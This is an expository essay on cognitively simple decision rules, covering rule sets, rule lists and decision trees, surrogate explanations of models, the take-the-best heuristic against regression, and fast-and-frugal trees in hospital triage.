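# Cognitive simplicity in decision rules and in explanations of models

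## What is a cognitively simple decision rule?

A decision rule specifies what to decide when a condition is met, such as refusing a loan if the applicant's income is below 20,000. A rule is cognitively simple when it belongs to a small set of rules, each with few conditions. Psychologists and marketing researchers study such rules as models of how people choose when time, information and attention are limited. Computer scientists write short rules to build predictive models that a person can read, or to describe models that are too complicated to read. Some of them cite the research on human choice to justify keeping their rules short, but it is not obvious that the research supports this.

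### Conditions, rules and three ways to arrange them

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone who missed a payment in the past year. It also refuses anyone who earns less than 20,000 and has no guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not). Everybody else gets the loan.

A condition, such as "income below 20,000", consists of an attribute (income), an operator (below) and a value (20,000). *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines it this way and calls it a "predicate". Other writers call it an "antecedent", but *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) uses that word for the whole if-part of a rule. Conditions joined by "and" form a conjunction, which is true only if every condition is true. A rule is a conjunction together with an outcome.

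The bank can write its policy as a rule set, a collection of if-then rules in no particular order:

- If income is below 20,000 and there is no guarantor, refuse.
- If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
- If no rule applies, approve.

The last line is a default. An applicant who earns 18,000, has no guarantor and missed a payment meets both rules. This causes no conflict because both lead to refusal. *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) builds classifiers of this form, "(A and B) or C", in which every rule predicts the same class. If the rules in a set predict different classes, two can match the same case and disagree, so the model needs a way to break the tie. In the experiments of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the default or the tie-breaker was used in 14% to 22% of cases, depending on the dataset,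 so reading only the rules would not have shown how the model handled those cases.

The same policy also fits a rule list, where order matters and the first rule that matches decides:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. Else, if income is 20,000 or more, approve.
3. Else, if there is a guarantor, approve.
4. Else, refuse.

Or the bank can draw a decision tree, which starts from one question and branches on the answer:

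- Did the applicant miss a payment in the past year?
  - Yes: refuse.
  - No: is income below 20,000?
    - No: approve.
    - Yes: is there a guarantor?
      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.

For an applicant with an income of 18,000, a guarantor and no missed payments, neither rule in the set matches, so the default approves the loan. In the list, the third rule approves it, and in the tree, the answers "no", "yes" and "yes" lead to approval. The three forms agree on every possible applicant. Other rules can also be written in all three forms because, as Lakkaraju and colleagues point out, sets, lists and trees have the same expressive power.

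### Two limits

Cognitive simplicity puts a ceiling on two quantities. *P* is the largest number of rules allowed, and *S* is the largest number of conditions allowed in any one rule. Together they cap the whole at *P* times *S* conditions. The loan policy gives different counts in different forms (the default, or final "else", does not count as a rule, and each path through the tree counts as one):

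| Form of the loan policy | Rules | Conditions in the longest rule | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rule list, as written | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rule list, with earlier rules spelled out | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Decision tree | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The list's third rule, "if there is a guarantor, approve", looks as short as a rule can be. But it applies only when the first two rules don't, so its full meaning is "if the applicant missed no payment, and income is below 20,000, and there is a guarantor, approve". This is Lakkaraju and colleagues' main complaint about rule lists. Each rule applies only if the conditions of all the rules above it are false, and a reader has to remember those hidden conditions or look back for them.

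So a limit such as *P* = 2 and *S* = 2 admits the rule set and excludes the tree, although both give every applicant the same decision. The number of conditions also depends on which outcome the rules describe. The bank's rules for refusal needed three conditions, but rules for approval would have needed four, in two rules of two conditions each: no missed payment and an income of at least 20,000, or no missed payment and a guarantor. Simplicity in this sense is a property of how a policy is written, so a claim that a policy "is simple" is incomplete unless it specifies the form.

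A cap on the number of rules does not limit the length of each rule, or vice versa. A bank that capped only the number of rules could still write a single rule with fifteen conditions. Something similar happens in practice, as Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) report in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*. Earlier methods, which minimised the number of rules first and only then the number of conditions, often produced very large rules, so they prefer to minimise the total size of the set. A cap on length alone would still permit hundreds of rules with one condition each.

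### Why expect people to decide this way?

The usual answer is bounded rationality, which means decision-making by agents with limited information, time and computing capacity. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon coined the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He had already made the argument in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which began from the "economic man" of standard theory, an imaginary person who can put a value on every possible outcome, rank all outcomes without gaps and attach a probability to each possible result of an uncertain action. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in any choice of real complexity.

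Simon's replacement requires much less of the chooser. Someone selling a house, with offers arriving one after another, decides that anything above 15,000 dollars is satisfactory and takes the first such offer. The threshold is called an aspiration level, and searching until an option reaches it is called satisficing. Simon also worked out that to set the best possible threshold for each day, the seller would need to know nearly everything about the probabilities of all future offers. A seller without that knowledge can start with a high threshold and adjust it as offers come in.

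Many choices involve several goods that have no common scale. Simon's example is a comparison of jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. The chooser can set a separate aspiration level for each and call a job satisfactory only if it reaches all of them. This is a conjunction of four conditions, so a high salary cannot make up for an unbearable climate. Like the loan example, it is a rule: if salary, climate, work and prestige are all good enough, accept the job.

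Simon's 1955 paper dealt with the limits of the chooser. His 1956 sequel turned to the environment, and added that its regularities allow the decision process to be simpler still. If nearly all the borrowers who default had also missed a payment the year before, a bank loses little by ignoring everything else it knows about its borrowers. Without that regularity, a rule based only on missed payments would be a bad one. Simon later compared the chooser's capacities and the structure of the task to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

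This is a reason to expect shortcuts of some kind, but it is far from enough to determine a value for *P* or *S*. Simon acknowledged that the 1955 proposals rested on "casual empiricism", and did not suggest that people use all of these simplifications all the time. People can also save effort without using shorter rules. In two chess positions that Simon tried, searching for a clearly good move instead of the best one cut the possible lines of play from about 10<sup>24</sup> to fewer than 100. That makes the search smaller, but it doesn't determine how many conditions a player checks when judging each position.

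### Rules that decide and rules that describe

In the loan example, the bank decides by applying the rules, so an applicant who reads them knows the actual grounds for refusal. Likewise, in the models of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the rule set is the classifier. But rules can also describe a decision that something else makes. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) use compact rule sets this way, to describe the behaviour of a black box, a separate model whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow. Yuan and colleagues note that the two kinds of rules look the same on the page and treat them alike, which is reasonable for studying the visual design of rules. The difference matters a great deal, however, when asking whether a rule is true of the model.

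A simple model trained to imitate a complex one is a surrogate. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*. One records the output of the complex model, or black box, for every case in the data, then trains a small decision tree on the same cases with those outputs in place of the true answers. Each path from the root to a leaf is read as a rule. The black boxes in their study make predictions from data with thousands of features, such as film viewing, supermarket purchases and Facebook "likes". They count even a linear model of such data as a black box, because nobody can take in that many weights.

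A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model it explains, and its accuracy is the share in which its output is correct.

A surrogate can predict outcomes more accurately than the model it is supposed to explain and still misdescribe that model. Suppose a bank's model sorts 1,000 past borrowers into those who would repay and those who would not, and gets 800 right. A surrogate of two short rules agrees with the model on 900 of them, so its fidelity is 90%. On each of the other 100 borrowers, one of the two must be right and the other wrong. If the surrogate is right on 70 of these, it gets 840 borrowers right in all, 40 more than the model. But it misstates the model's prediction for all 100, and in 70 of those cases it hides a mistake the model made.

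### Four claims in one word

Someone who defends short rules because they are "simple" may mean that they predict well, that people decide by them, that people can use them, or that they describe a model truthfully. The first and last of these claims need not both be true, as the example of the imaginary surrogate shows, and the same is just as easily the case for any other pair.

A loan officer who rejects everyone from a certain district uses a rule with a single condition, but that rule may predict repayment very poorly. The bank's two rules might forecast defaults very well and still not describe how its experienced officers decide, if those officers weigh a dozen facts about each applicant. An applicant may be able to read the two rules and apply them correctly in a few seconds, even though the model's refusal of the loan depended on a factor that isn't in them. A surrogate with 400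 rules might match its model in every case and still be of no use to anyone.

A short rule is not necessarily usable either. Ramon and colleagues doubt that a single Facebook "like" or card payment means much to a reader without the rest of the person's behaviour. A rule with one such condition has the smallest possible *S*, but its reader may still learn nothing from it.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can test whether rules predict well by applying them to new cases. They can study people's choices to learn whether people decide by the rules, and give people rules and a task to learn whether they can use them. Measuring fidelity requires a comparison with the model but no human subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction within the study of bounded rationality, between descriptive theories of how people decide, prescriptive theories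 of how they ought to decide, and normative theories, which supply the standard for judging a decision. The descriptive claim that people decide by short rules supports the prescription to keep explanations short only when combined with a standard for what makes an explanation good.

Ramon and colleagues use the number of rules in an explanation as a proxy for how well a person can comprehend it. They briefly defend limiting that number with research on decision-making, which they say shows that people rely on relatively simple rules because their cognitive capacity is limited and they avoid excess effort. They cite Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein's work on fast decision strategies, John Sweller's work on mental load in problem solving, and a study by John Hauser and colleagues of how consumers narrow down the products they will consider. The phrase "cognitive simplicity" comes from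 the consumer study, which shares an author, Theodoros Evgeniou, with Ramon and colleagues' paper. In line with these arguments, Ramon and colleagues allow their explanations at most 32 rules with at most five conditions each.

Those two numbers express the same limit. A tree with at most five yes-or-no questions on any path has at most 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, endpoints, and each endpoint is a rule. A full tree of that depth has 32 rules with five conditions each, or 160 conditions in total, compared with three in the bank's rule set, so it may not be simple in the sense used in the consumer research.

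The larger difficulty is that the cited research concerns people making their own choices or solving problems, while the limit applies to a text that people read to understand a machine. Evidence that a shopper screens cameras by two features is not enough to conclude that a classifier with thousands of features is best explained by a few short rules. That conclusion needs a further premise, perhaps that people most easily understand the kind of rule they themselves use to decide, and that the shortened rules still describe the classifier accurately enough. Ramon and colleagues measure fidelity, which bears on the second part of that premise. They do not measure comprehension, which they say would require experiments with people.

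## How can a rule that ignores information predict well?

A heuristic is a decision strategy that ignores part of the available information. This saves effort, but decision theorists commonly assumed that it also reduced accuracy. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) tested that assumption with a quiz question about which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Ramon and colleagues cite this line of work when they defend short explanations, but the 1996 paper is about accuracy. It assumes that people use the heuristic and measures how often they would be right.

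### Take-the-best and tallying

A cue is a feature from which someone infers something unknown. Having a team in the top soccer league is a cue to a city's size, because large cities have such teams more often than small ones. The heuristic called take-the-best compares two cities on one cue at a time:

1. Search rule: look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
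3. Decision rule: choose the city that has it, and ignore all the remaining cues.

If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses. The recognition principle applies before the search begins, so someone who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one straight away.

The validity of a cue is the share of pairs it gets right, among the pairs it can decide:

*v* = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

*R* is the number of pairs in which the city with the cue is larger, and *W* is the number in which it is smaller. Pairs that tie on the cue do not count. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. In about 30% of the pairs, only one city had a top-league soccer team. The city with the team was larger in 87% of those pairs, so the soccer cue has a validity of 0.87. A cue with perfect validity can still be almost useless if it applies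 to few pairs. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, but it decides only the 82 pairs that include Berlin.

Tallying needs no order of cues. It counts the favourable cues for each city, gives each the same weight, and picks the city with the higher count. Here are the nine cues for Dortmund and Düsseldorf, from the data that Gigerenzer and Goldstein used:

| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Düsseldorf |
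|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Top-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | no |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | yes | no |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

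The cities tie on the first two cues, so take-the-best moves to the next one, whether the city has a soccer team. Dortmund has one and Düsseldorf does not, so the search stops and the rule picks Dortmund. This is correct, as Dortmund has 599,055 inhabitants and Düsseldorf has 575,794. Tallying counts five favourable cues for each city, so it has to guess. Weighted tallying, which adds up the validities of the favourable cues, wrongly picks Düsseldorf, because being a state capital with a one-letter licence plate (0.77 + 0.75) outweighs having a soccer team and lying in the industrial belt (0.87 + 0.56).

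Take-the-best is noncompensatory, meaning that good values on some features cannot make up for a bad value on another, just as a high salary could not make up for an unbearable climate in Simon's example of choosing a job. This sometimes leads to the wrong answer. Essen had 626,973 inhabitants but no top-league team, so take-the-best ranks it below Dortmund, a smaller city that had one.

Take-the-best decides each pair on one cue, but its full description is long because the deciding cue varies from pair to pair. As a rule list, take-the-best with nine cues needs eighteen rules, because each cue can favour either city. The last two rules apply only to pairs that tie on the first eight cues. By the measures *P* and *S*, this list is much longer than the bank's loan policy. Take-the-best is simple in that a person looks up few facts in a typical case.

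### The competition on German cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that would beat take-the-best, and tested five of these methods against it. They simulated people who recognised from none to all of the 83 cities and knew between 0% and 100% of the facts about those they recognised. Each simulated person answered all 3,403 questions with each method.

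The most demanding competitor was multiple regression. It estimates a weight for every cue from the data, allowing for the overlap between cues, and predicts each city's population from the weighted sum. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best got 65.8% of the pairs right, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, out of a possible 20 (nine cues and recognition for each of the two cities).

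The regression weights were fitted to the true populations of all 83 cities, including cities that the simulated person had never heard of. This gave regression an advantage, but it also means that the competition did not test predictions for new cities.

Recognition also contributes a good deal to the scores. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them will recognise exactly one city in about half the pairs. The person picks that city, which is right 80% of the time (a figure based on a survey of 26 students in Chicago). In the other pairs, the person guesses, so the expected score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65%. If the same person recognised every city but knew nothing else about them, the score would fall to 50%.

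Recognition also explains why two of the competitors did badly, at about 62%. One was the unit-weight linear model, also called Dawes's rule after the psychologist Robyn Dawes. It subtracts the number of unfavourable cues from the number of favourable ones. Most German cities lack most of the nine features, so a familiar city often scored lower than one the person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the recognition principle to these two methods, the gap vanished. If the person knows every fact about both cities, Dawes's rule and tallying always agree, because a city with *t* favourable cues out of *n* scores *t* − (*n* − *t*), or 2*t* − *n*, which increases with *t*.

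### Twenty data sets and new cases

Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) collected twenty data sets to test prediction methods, on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity and school drop-out rates. The data sets had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. They set up each method on a random half of the objects and tested it on the other half. The recognition principle played no part, because every object was known.

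One task in *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) was to judge which of two American cities had more homeless people per million inhabitants. Rent control was the most valid of the six cues, with a validity of 0.90. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so take-the-best picks Los Angeles after checking one cue. Los Angeles and New York differ only on the sixth cue, a shortage of public housing. It gets both comparisons right, but the second takes as much searching as a method that uses all six cues.

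*Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) gives the averages for all twenty data sets. The minimalist heuristic in the table is take-the-best with the cues in random order.

| Method | Correct on new cases | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Cues looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 71% | 75% | 2.4 |
| Dawes's rule | 69% | 73% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 77% | 7.7 |
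| Minimalist | 65% | 69% | 2.2 |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases it had been fitted to, but its accuracy fell by nine points on new ones. Take-the-best fell by four points and was more accurate than regression on the new cases. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall asking audiences at their talks to guess the result. Experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to score five to ten points below regression, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

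That lead is an average, though, and it almost disappears on the best-known data set. In *Reproducing Results*, Whitmore (2021) reran the test on the German cities alone, randomly splitting them in half 200 times. (Whitmore is cited as Czerlinski for the 1999 test.) On new cities, take-the-best was right in 71.0% of pairs, regression in 70.8% and Dawes's rule in 70.2%. On this task, take-the-best is about as accurate as its rivals but needs fewer facts.

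Dawes and others had already found in the 1970s that equal weights predicted almost as well as regression weights and sometimes better. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, distinguished members of Dawes's audiences told him that these results were "impossible". Those early comparisons were slightly unfair to regression, because only regression had to predict cases outside the sample used to set its weights. The comparison on the twenty data sets removed this imbalance, and equal weights still predicted better by one point.

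### Overfitting, bias and variance

Regression's nine-point drop is an example of overfitting, which means fitting chance features of a sample and so predicting new cases less well. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate it with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted increasingly flexible curves to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves always fitted the sampled days more closely. Predictions for the remaining days improved up to a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) and then got worse, because the more flexible curves also followed chance variation in the sample. Forecasters had met the same problem earlier. In *Fast and frugal forecasting*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) describe a 1979 comparison of 22 forecasting models on 111 business and economic series. A very simple model, based mainly on the latest observations, predicted better than complex models that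 fitted the past more closely.

Statisticians split the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance + noise

Suppose we draw many samples of the same size and apply a method to each. Bias is the difference between the method's average result and the truth. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

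Suppose a city has 100,000 inhabitants. One method estimates 80,000 from half of the samples and 120,000 from the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 20<sup>2</sup>, or 400 (counting in thousands). Another method estimates 88,000 from half of the samples and 92,000 from the other half. Its average is 10,000 too low, so its squared bias is 10<sup>2</sup>, or 100, but its variance is only 4. Leaving noise aside, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 104 for the biased method and 400 for the unbiased one.

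The same thing happened when Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to artificial temperatures generated from a known curve of degree 3. Curves of degree 2 predicted better than curves of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curves could have the right shape.

They apply this to take-the-best. Lower bias can't give the heuristic an advantage, because practically all its rivals can reproduce any pattern of answers that it can give. So if it predicts better, its results must vary less from sample to sample. They trace the low variance to the way it orders the cues. Take-the-best computes each cue's validity separately and ignores how the cues overlap. Regression and the other complex methods try to estimate the overlap, but do so poorly from a small sample.

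To check this, they compared take-the-best with a version that differs only in how it orders the cues. After choosing each cue, this version recalculates the validity of the remaining cues using only the pairs still undecided. It therefore accounts for the overlap between cues and fits known data better, but on new German cities it did worse than plain take-the-best and about as well as the complex methods. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a similar result, also on German cities. Of all 362,880 orders of the nine cues, the one that was most accurate on half of the cities predicted the other half less accurately than the simple order by validity did.

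Both versions stop at the first cue that separates the cities and ignore the rest, so stopping early cannot explain the difference between them. These experiments are good evidence that ignoring the overlap between cues can improve predictions, but they do not show that ignoring the cues themselves does.

### When can later cues be ignored without loss?

Gigerenzer and his co-workers use the term ecological rationality for the fit between a heuristic and the structure of its environment. They report that Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage (2002) identified one structure that fits take-the-best exactly.

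Suppose a linear rule gives a city *w*<sub>1</sub> points for having the first cue, *w*<sub>2</sub> for the second, and so on up to *w*<sub>n</sub>, and picks the city with more points. Cities A and B tie on every cue before cue *k*, which A has and B lacks. At this point A leads by *w*<sub>k</sub>. The worst that can still happen to A is that B has all the later cues and A has none of them. So A is certain to win if

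*w*<sub>k</sub> > *w*<sub>k+1</sub> + *w*<sub>k+2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>

Under the noncompensatory condition, each weight in the linear rule exceeds the sum of all later weights. The first cue that separates two cities then always determines the choice, so the linear rule makes the same choice as take-the-best, provided that both rank the cues in the same order.

The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition because each is larger than the sum of the weights after it. The weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 do not, because 4 is less than 3 + 2 + 1. Suppose A has only the first cue, and B has only the second and third. Take-the-best picks A, but the linear rule with these weights picks B, by five points to four.

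Such clashes can be rare even when the weights fail the condition. Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 possible profiles for a city, which form 120 pairs. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the linear rule contradicts take-the-best on three of these pairs, ties on five and agrees on the other 112. In real data some profiles are much more common than others, so the rate of disagreement could be higher or lower.

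Gigerenzer and colleagues found noncompensatory linear weights in only four of the twenty data sets, too few to explain the overall result by themselves. Özgür Şimşek (2013) found that noncompensatory structure was common in 51 natural data sets, along with two related patterns, dominance and cumulative dominance. One city dominates another if it has every cue that the other has, and at least one more. In that case take-the-best, tallying and any linear rule with positive weights all pick the same city. Cumulative dominance is a weaker requirement. It holds if, going down the list of cues, one city's running count never falls behind the other's and is ahead at least once. Any linear rule whose positive weights get smaller down the list will then pick that city. Where such patterns are common, a simple rule can match a linear one on most pairs even if the weights fail the noncompensatory condition.

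How well take-the-best does against equal weights also depends on the number of cues. Telling *N* objects apart takes at least log<sub>2</sub> *N* yes-or-no cues, so eight objects need at least three. Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce when there are no more cues than this minimum, and report that take-the-best then beats equal weights in most environments with fewer than 1,000 objects. Equal weights gain as the number of cues grows, because several other cues can make up for a mistake on one. Information about the 83 German cities is not scarce, because log<sub>2</sub> 83 is about 6.4 and there are nine cues.

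Hogarth and Karelaia used twenty simulated and four empirical data sets to map the "regions of rationality", the conditions in which heuristics do and do not work. They found that sensible heuristics generally make similar choices in many environments. This makes the success of take-the-best less surprising, but it also suggests that other sensible heuristics would often do about as well.

The noncompensatory condition concerns the true weights, but a person or a computer has to learn the order of the cues from a sample, so a suitable environment doesn't guarantee success when the sample is small. Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that no linear model can predict better than take-the-best in a noncompensatory environment, which is true if take-the-best has the right order. In one of Gigerenzer and Brighton's artificial environments, which was noncompensatory and had uncorrelated cues, take-the-best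 had no bias but still predicted worse than the version that recalculates validities, because its variance was higher. In another environment, where every cue correlated as strongly as possible with the outcome, take-the-best predicted better.

### Rival methods and the cost of an order

Some researchers doubt that take-the-best is better than other ways of learning from examples. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) compared it on the German cities with four methods other than regression: a neural network, two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to stored ones, and a program that learns decision trees. Take-the-best performed well, but not noticeably better than the others. Chater and colleagues saw no strong reason to prefer it as a model of the mind.

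Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the test favoured methods that overfit. Take-the-best matched or beat its rivals when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind with larger samples. But the test cases included the training cities, so a method could score well by fitting those closely. When Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 and tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best came first at every sample size. An analysis of twenty data sets found that it usually did.

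This is a convincing answer on accuracy, but it doesn't address the other half of the objection, that a method's accuracy is little evidence of whether people use it. Take-the-best also didn't beat every rival. In a separate study on the twenty data sets, which Gigerenzer and colleagues summarise, a Bayesian network that took days to compute was up to three percentage points more accurate than take-the-best on new cases. Naive Bayes, a much simpler method that uses every cue but treats the cues as independent given the outcome, came between the two. Ignoring the overlap between cues did little harm and using all of them helped slightly, which fits the experiments on cue order.

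Another objection, from Michael Dougherty, Ana Franco-Watkins and Rick Thomas (2008), is that take-the-best looks simple only because someone has already put the cues in order. To learn the order from experience, a person would have to track how often each cue had been right and wrong. In the test on German cities, half of the cities made about 800 pairs, so working out the validities of the nine cues meant checking about 7,200 comparisons.

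One reply is that people need not calculate the order themselves. They may learn it from others, and a ranking requires less precision than a set of regression weights. But a good order still matters. The minimalist heuristic, which looks up cues in random order, gets 65% of new cases right, six percentage points fewer than take-the-best and three fewer than regression. Without a good order, then, deciding on one cue is less accurate than using all of them. Short rules in general may be easy to apply only after someone has done the hard work of finding the right conditions.

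### Ignoring information or giving it less weight

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, question whether ignoring information is ever the best policy. Bayesian inference starts with an assumption, called a prior, and adjusts it to fit the data. Suppose the prior is that all cues deserve equal weight. If it is very weak, the data determine the weights, and the result is ordinary regression. A stronger prior keeps the weights closer together. If it is infinitely strong, the weights stay equal whatever the data, and the result is tallying. Parpart, Jones and Love prove that tallying and take-the-best are both limiting cases of this kind, with different priors.

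Regression and the heuristics are therefore the two ends of a scale. In all of the simulations, the best predictions came from models in between, which gave some information less weight without discarding it. On this view, heuristics predict well because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of many environments, but they would predict better if they didn't hold to those assumptions whatever the data show.

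This agrees with the bias-variance argument about why heuristics can beat regression, because a strong prior adds bias but reduces variance. The disagreement is over whether the prior should be as strong as possible. A defender of heuristics can point out that finding the right strength takes data and computation, which a person comparing two cities from memory does not have. A bank with a computer and thousands of past loans has both, and its best-predicting model may well give every cue a fractional weight, which the bank could not write down as a few short rules.

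Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, concludes that it can be optimal to stop after a few of the most valid cues, which seems to contradict Parpart, Jones and Love. Bogdan considers someone who does not know how reliable their own evidence is. Each further cue tells this person something about the world but also commits them more firmly to a view of that reliability, and the model penalises that commitment. If very high or very low reliability is likely enough, the penalty eventually outweighs the gain, and under one further condition the person makes the same choices as take-the-best. The two results are compatible because Bogdan's model minimises a quantity that includes this penalty, while Parpart, Jones and Love compare models by accuracy alone.

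Bogdan's experiment tested language models and varied the number of reasoning steps rather than the number of cues. On questions without a settled answer, longer reasoning lowered the models' scores by about 17 percentage points. This is evidence about how long a language model should reason, but it doesn't establish how many cues a rule for comparing cities or borrowers should use.

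## How do short rules perform in hospitals, courts and banks?

Take-the-best compares two options, but a doctor or a judge usually has to put a single case into one of two classes. For such decisions, Gigerenzer and his co-workers use fast-and-frugal trees, which also check one cue at a time and often stop early. Researchers have tested these trees and other short rules on the records of patients, defendants and banks, but they have much less evidence about what happens when professionals use these rules.

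### Fast-and-frugal trees

A fast-and-frugal tree is a decision tree that asks one question at a time and can stop after any of them. A tree with *n* questions has *n* + 1 exits, two at the last question and one at each of the others. The tree for the bank's loan policy was of this kind, with three questions and four exits.

*A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) describes a tree that New York paramedics used on September 11, 2001, to decide which of the injured needed immediate treatment. Anyone who can walk can wait. Anyone else needs immediate treatment if they are not breathing or if they fail a check of breathing rate, circulation or the ability to follow simple commands. This tree has five questions and six exits. A full tree, with a separate exit for every combination of answers, would have 32 exits, the most that Ramon and colleagues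 allow in an explanation.

Another well-known tree sorts patients with a suspected heart attack:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the "ST segment", a part of the heartbeat's trace? If yes, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If no, use a regular bed.
3. Is any other warning sign present, such as an earlier heart attack? If yes, send the patient to the unit. If no, use a regular bed.

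At every question except the last, the designer chooses whether a "yes" ends the search and sends the patient to the unit, or a "no" ends it and sends the patient to a regular bed. For n cues in a fixed order, this gives 2<sup>n−1</sup> exit patterns, so three cues have four. Three cues also have six possible orders, which makes 24 trees, but only eight different policies because many of the trees make the same decisions. For example, if the first two questions both have exits to the unit, any "yes" sends the patient there, whatever the order.

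### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a patient who needs the unit and goes to a regular bed. A false alarm is a patient who goes to the unit without needing it. Luan and colleagues kept the order of the three questions and compared all four exit patterns on the records of 89 patients:

| Exits at the first two questions | Who goes to the unit | Combinations of answers that lead there (out of 8) | Bias *c* |
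|---|---|---|---|
| Unit, unit | Anyone with at least one of the three signs | 7 | −1.47 |
| Unit, bed (the tree above) | Anyone with an ST change, or with both other signs | 5 | −0.88 |
| Bed, unit | Anyone with an ST change and at least one other sign | 3 | −0.31 |
| Bed, bed | Only patients with all three signs | 1 | 0.37 |

The last column uses a measure from signal detection theory, the statistical study of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty:

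*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of patients needing the unit who go there, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other patients who go there. The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is zero. A negative *c* means that the tree is biased towards sending patients to the unit. The first two trees in the table missed nobody who needed the unit, but they produced more false alarms.

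The first difference between two exit patterns determines which tree favours the unit more. Suppose trees U and B are identical up to a question where U has an exit to the unit and B has an exit to a bed. U sends every patient with a "yes" at this question to the unit, while in B only patients with a "yes" can still get there. So U sends to the unit everyone whom B sends there, whatever questions follow. U therefore can't have more misses than B or fewer false alarms, even if all of U's later exits lead to beds and all of B's lead to the unit.

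### One tree in several formats

As a rule list, the coronary-care tree has one condition per line:

1. If the ST segment has changed, use the unit.
2. Else, if chest pain is not the main complaint, use a regular bed.
3. Else, if another warning sign is present, use the unit.
4. Else, use a regular bed.

In a rule set, each rule has to make sense without the others, so the hidden conditions come back:

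- If the ST segment has changed, use the unit.
- If the ST segment has not changed and chest pain is not the main complaint, use a regular bed.
- If the ST segment has not changed, chest pain is the main complaint and another warning sign is present, use the unit.
- If the ST segment has not changed, chest pain is the main complaint and no other warning sign is present, use a regular bed.

The longest rules now have three conditions, and the total number of conditions has grown from three to nine. For a tree with *n* cues, the total grows from *n* to *n*(*n* + 3)/2, so the paramedics' five questions become 20 conditions.

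A shorter rule set makes the regular bed the default and has two rules for sending a patient to the unit, one for an ST change and one for chest pain together with another warning sign. Its longest rule has two conditions. But "another warning sign" covers five separate findings. If each finding counts as its own condition and conditions can be joined only by "and", the two rules become six, with eleven conditions in all. The same tree can therefore have one, two or three conditions in its longest rule. As with the loan policy, the number depends on the format, but here it also depends on what counts as one condition.

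### The coronary-care tree

The tree comes from *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997), a study at a 100-bed rural hospital. In 1984 and 1985, the hospital's family-practice residents (doctors in training) put 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble in the coronary care unit, although only 22% turned out to have had a heart attack. Green and Mehr tried to change this with a pocket card, separate from the tree, that gave the probability of acute heart disease for each combination of seven yes-or-no findings. They calculated the probabilities by logistic regression (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes). For a year, residents had the card in alternate weeks. They put 57% of patients in the unit when they had it and 53% when they did not, so the card made no detectable difference.

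But both figures were far below 90%. The share had already fallen to 56% in the six months before the trial, after Green explained the chart at a departmental conference. Residents now sent fewer patients to the unit unnecessarily, without missing more heart attacks. In interviews after the trial, they remembered the seven findings but not the probabilities. Green and Mehr suggest that the residents had learned which findings to look at and no longer paid attention to ones that predict little.

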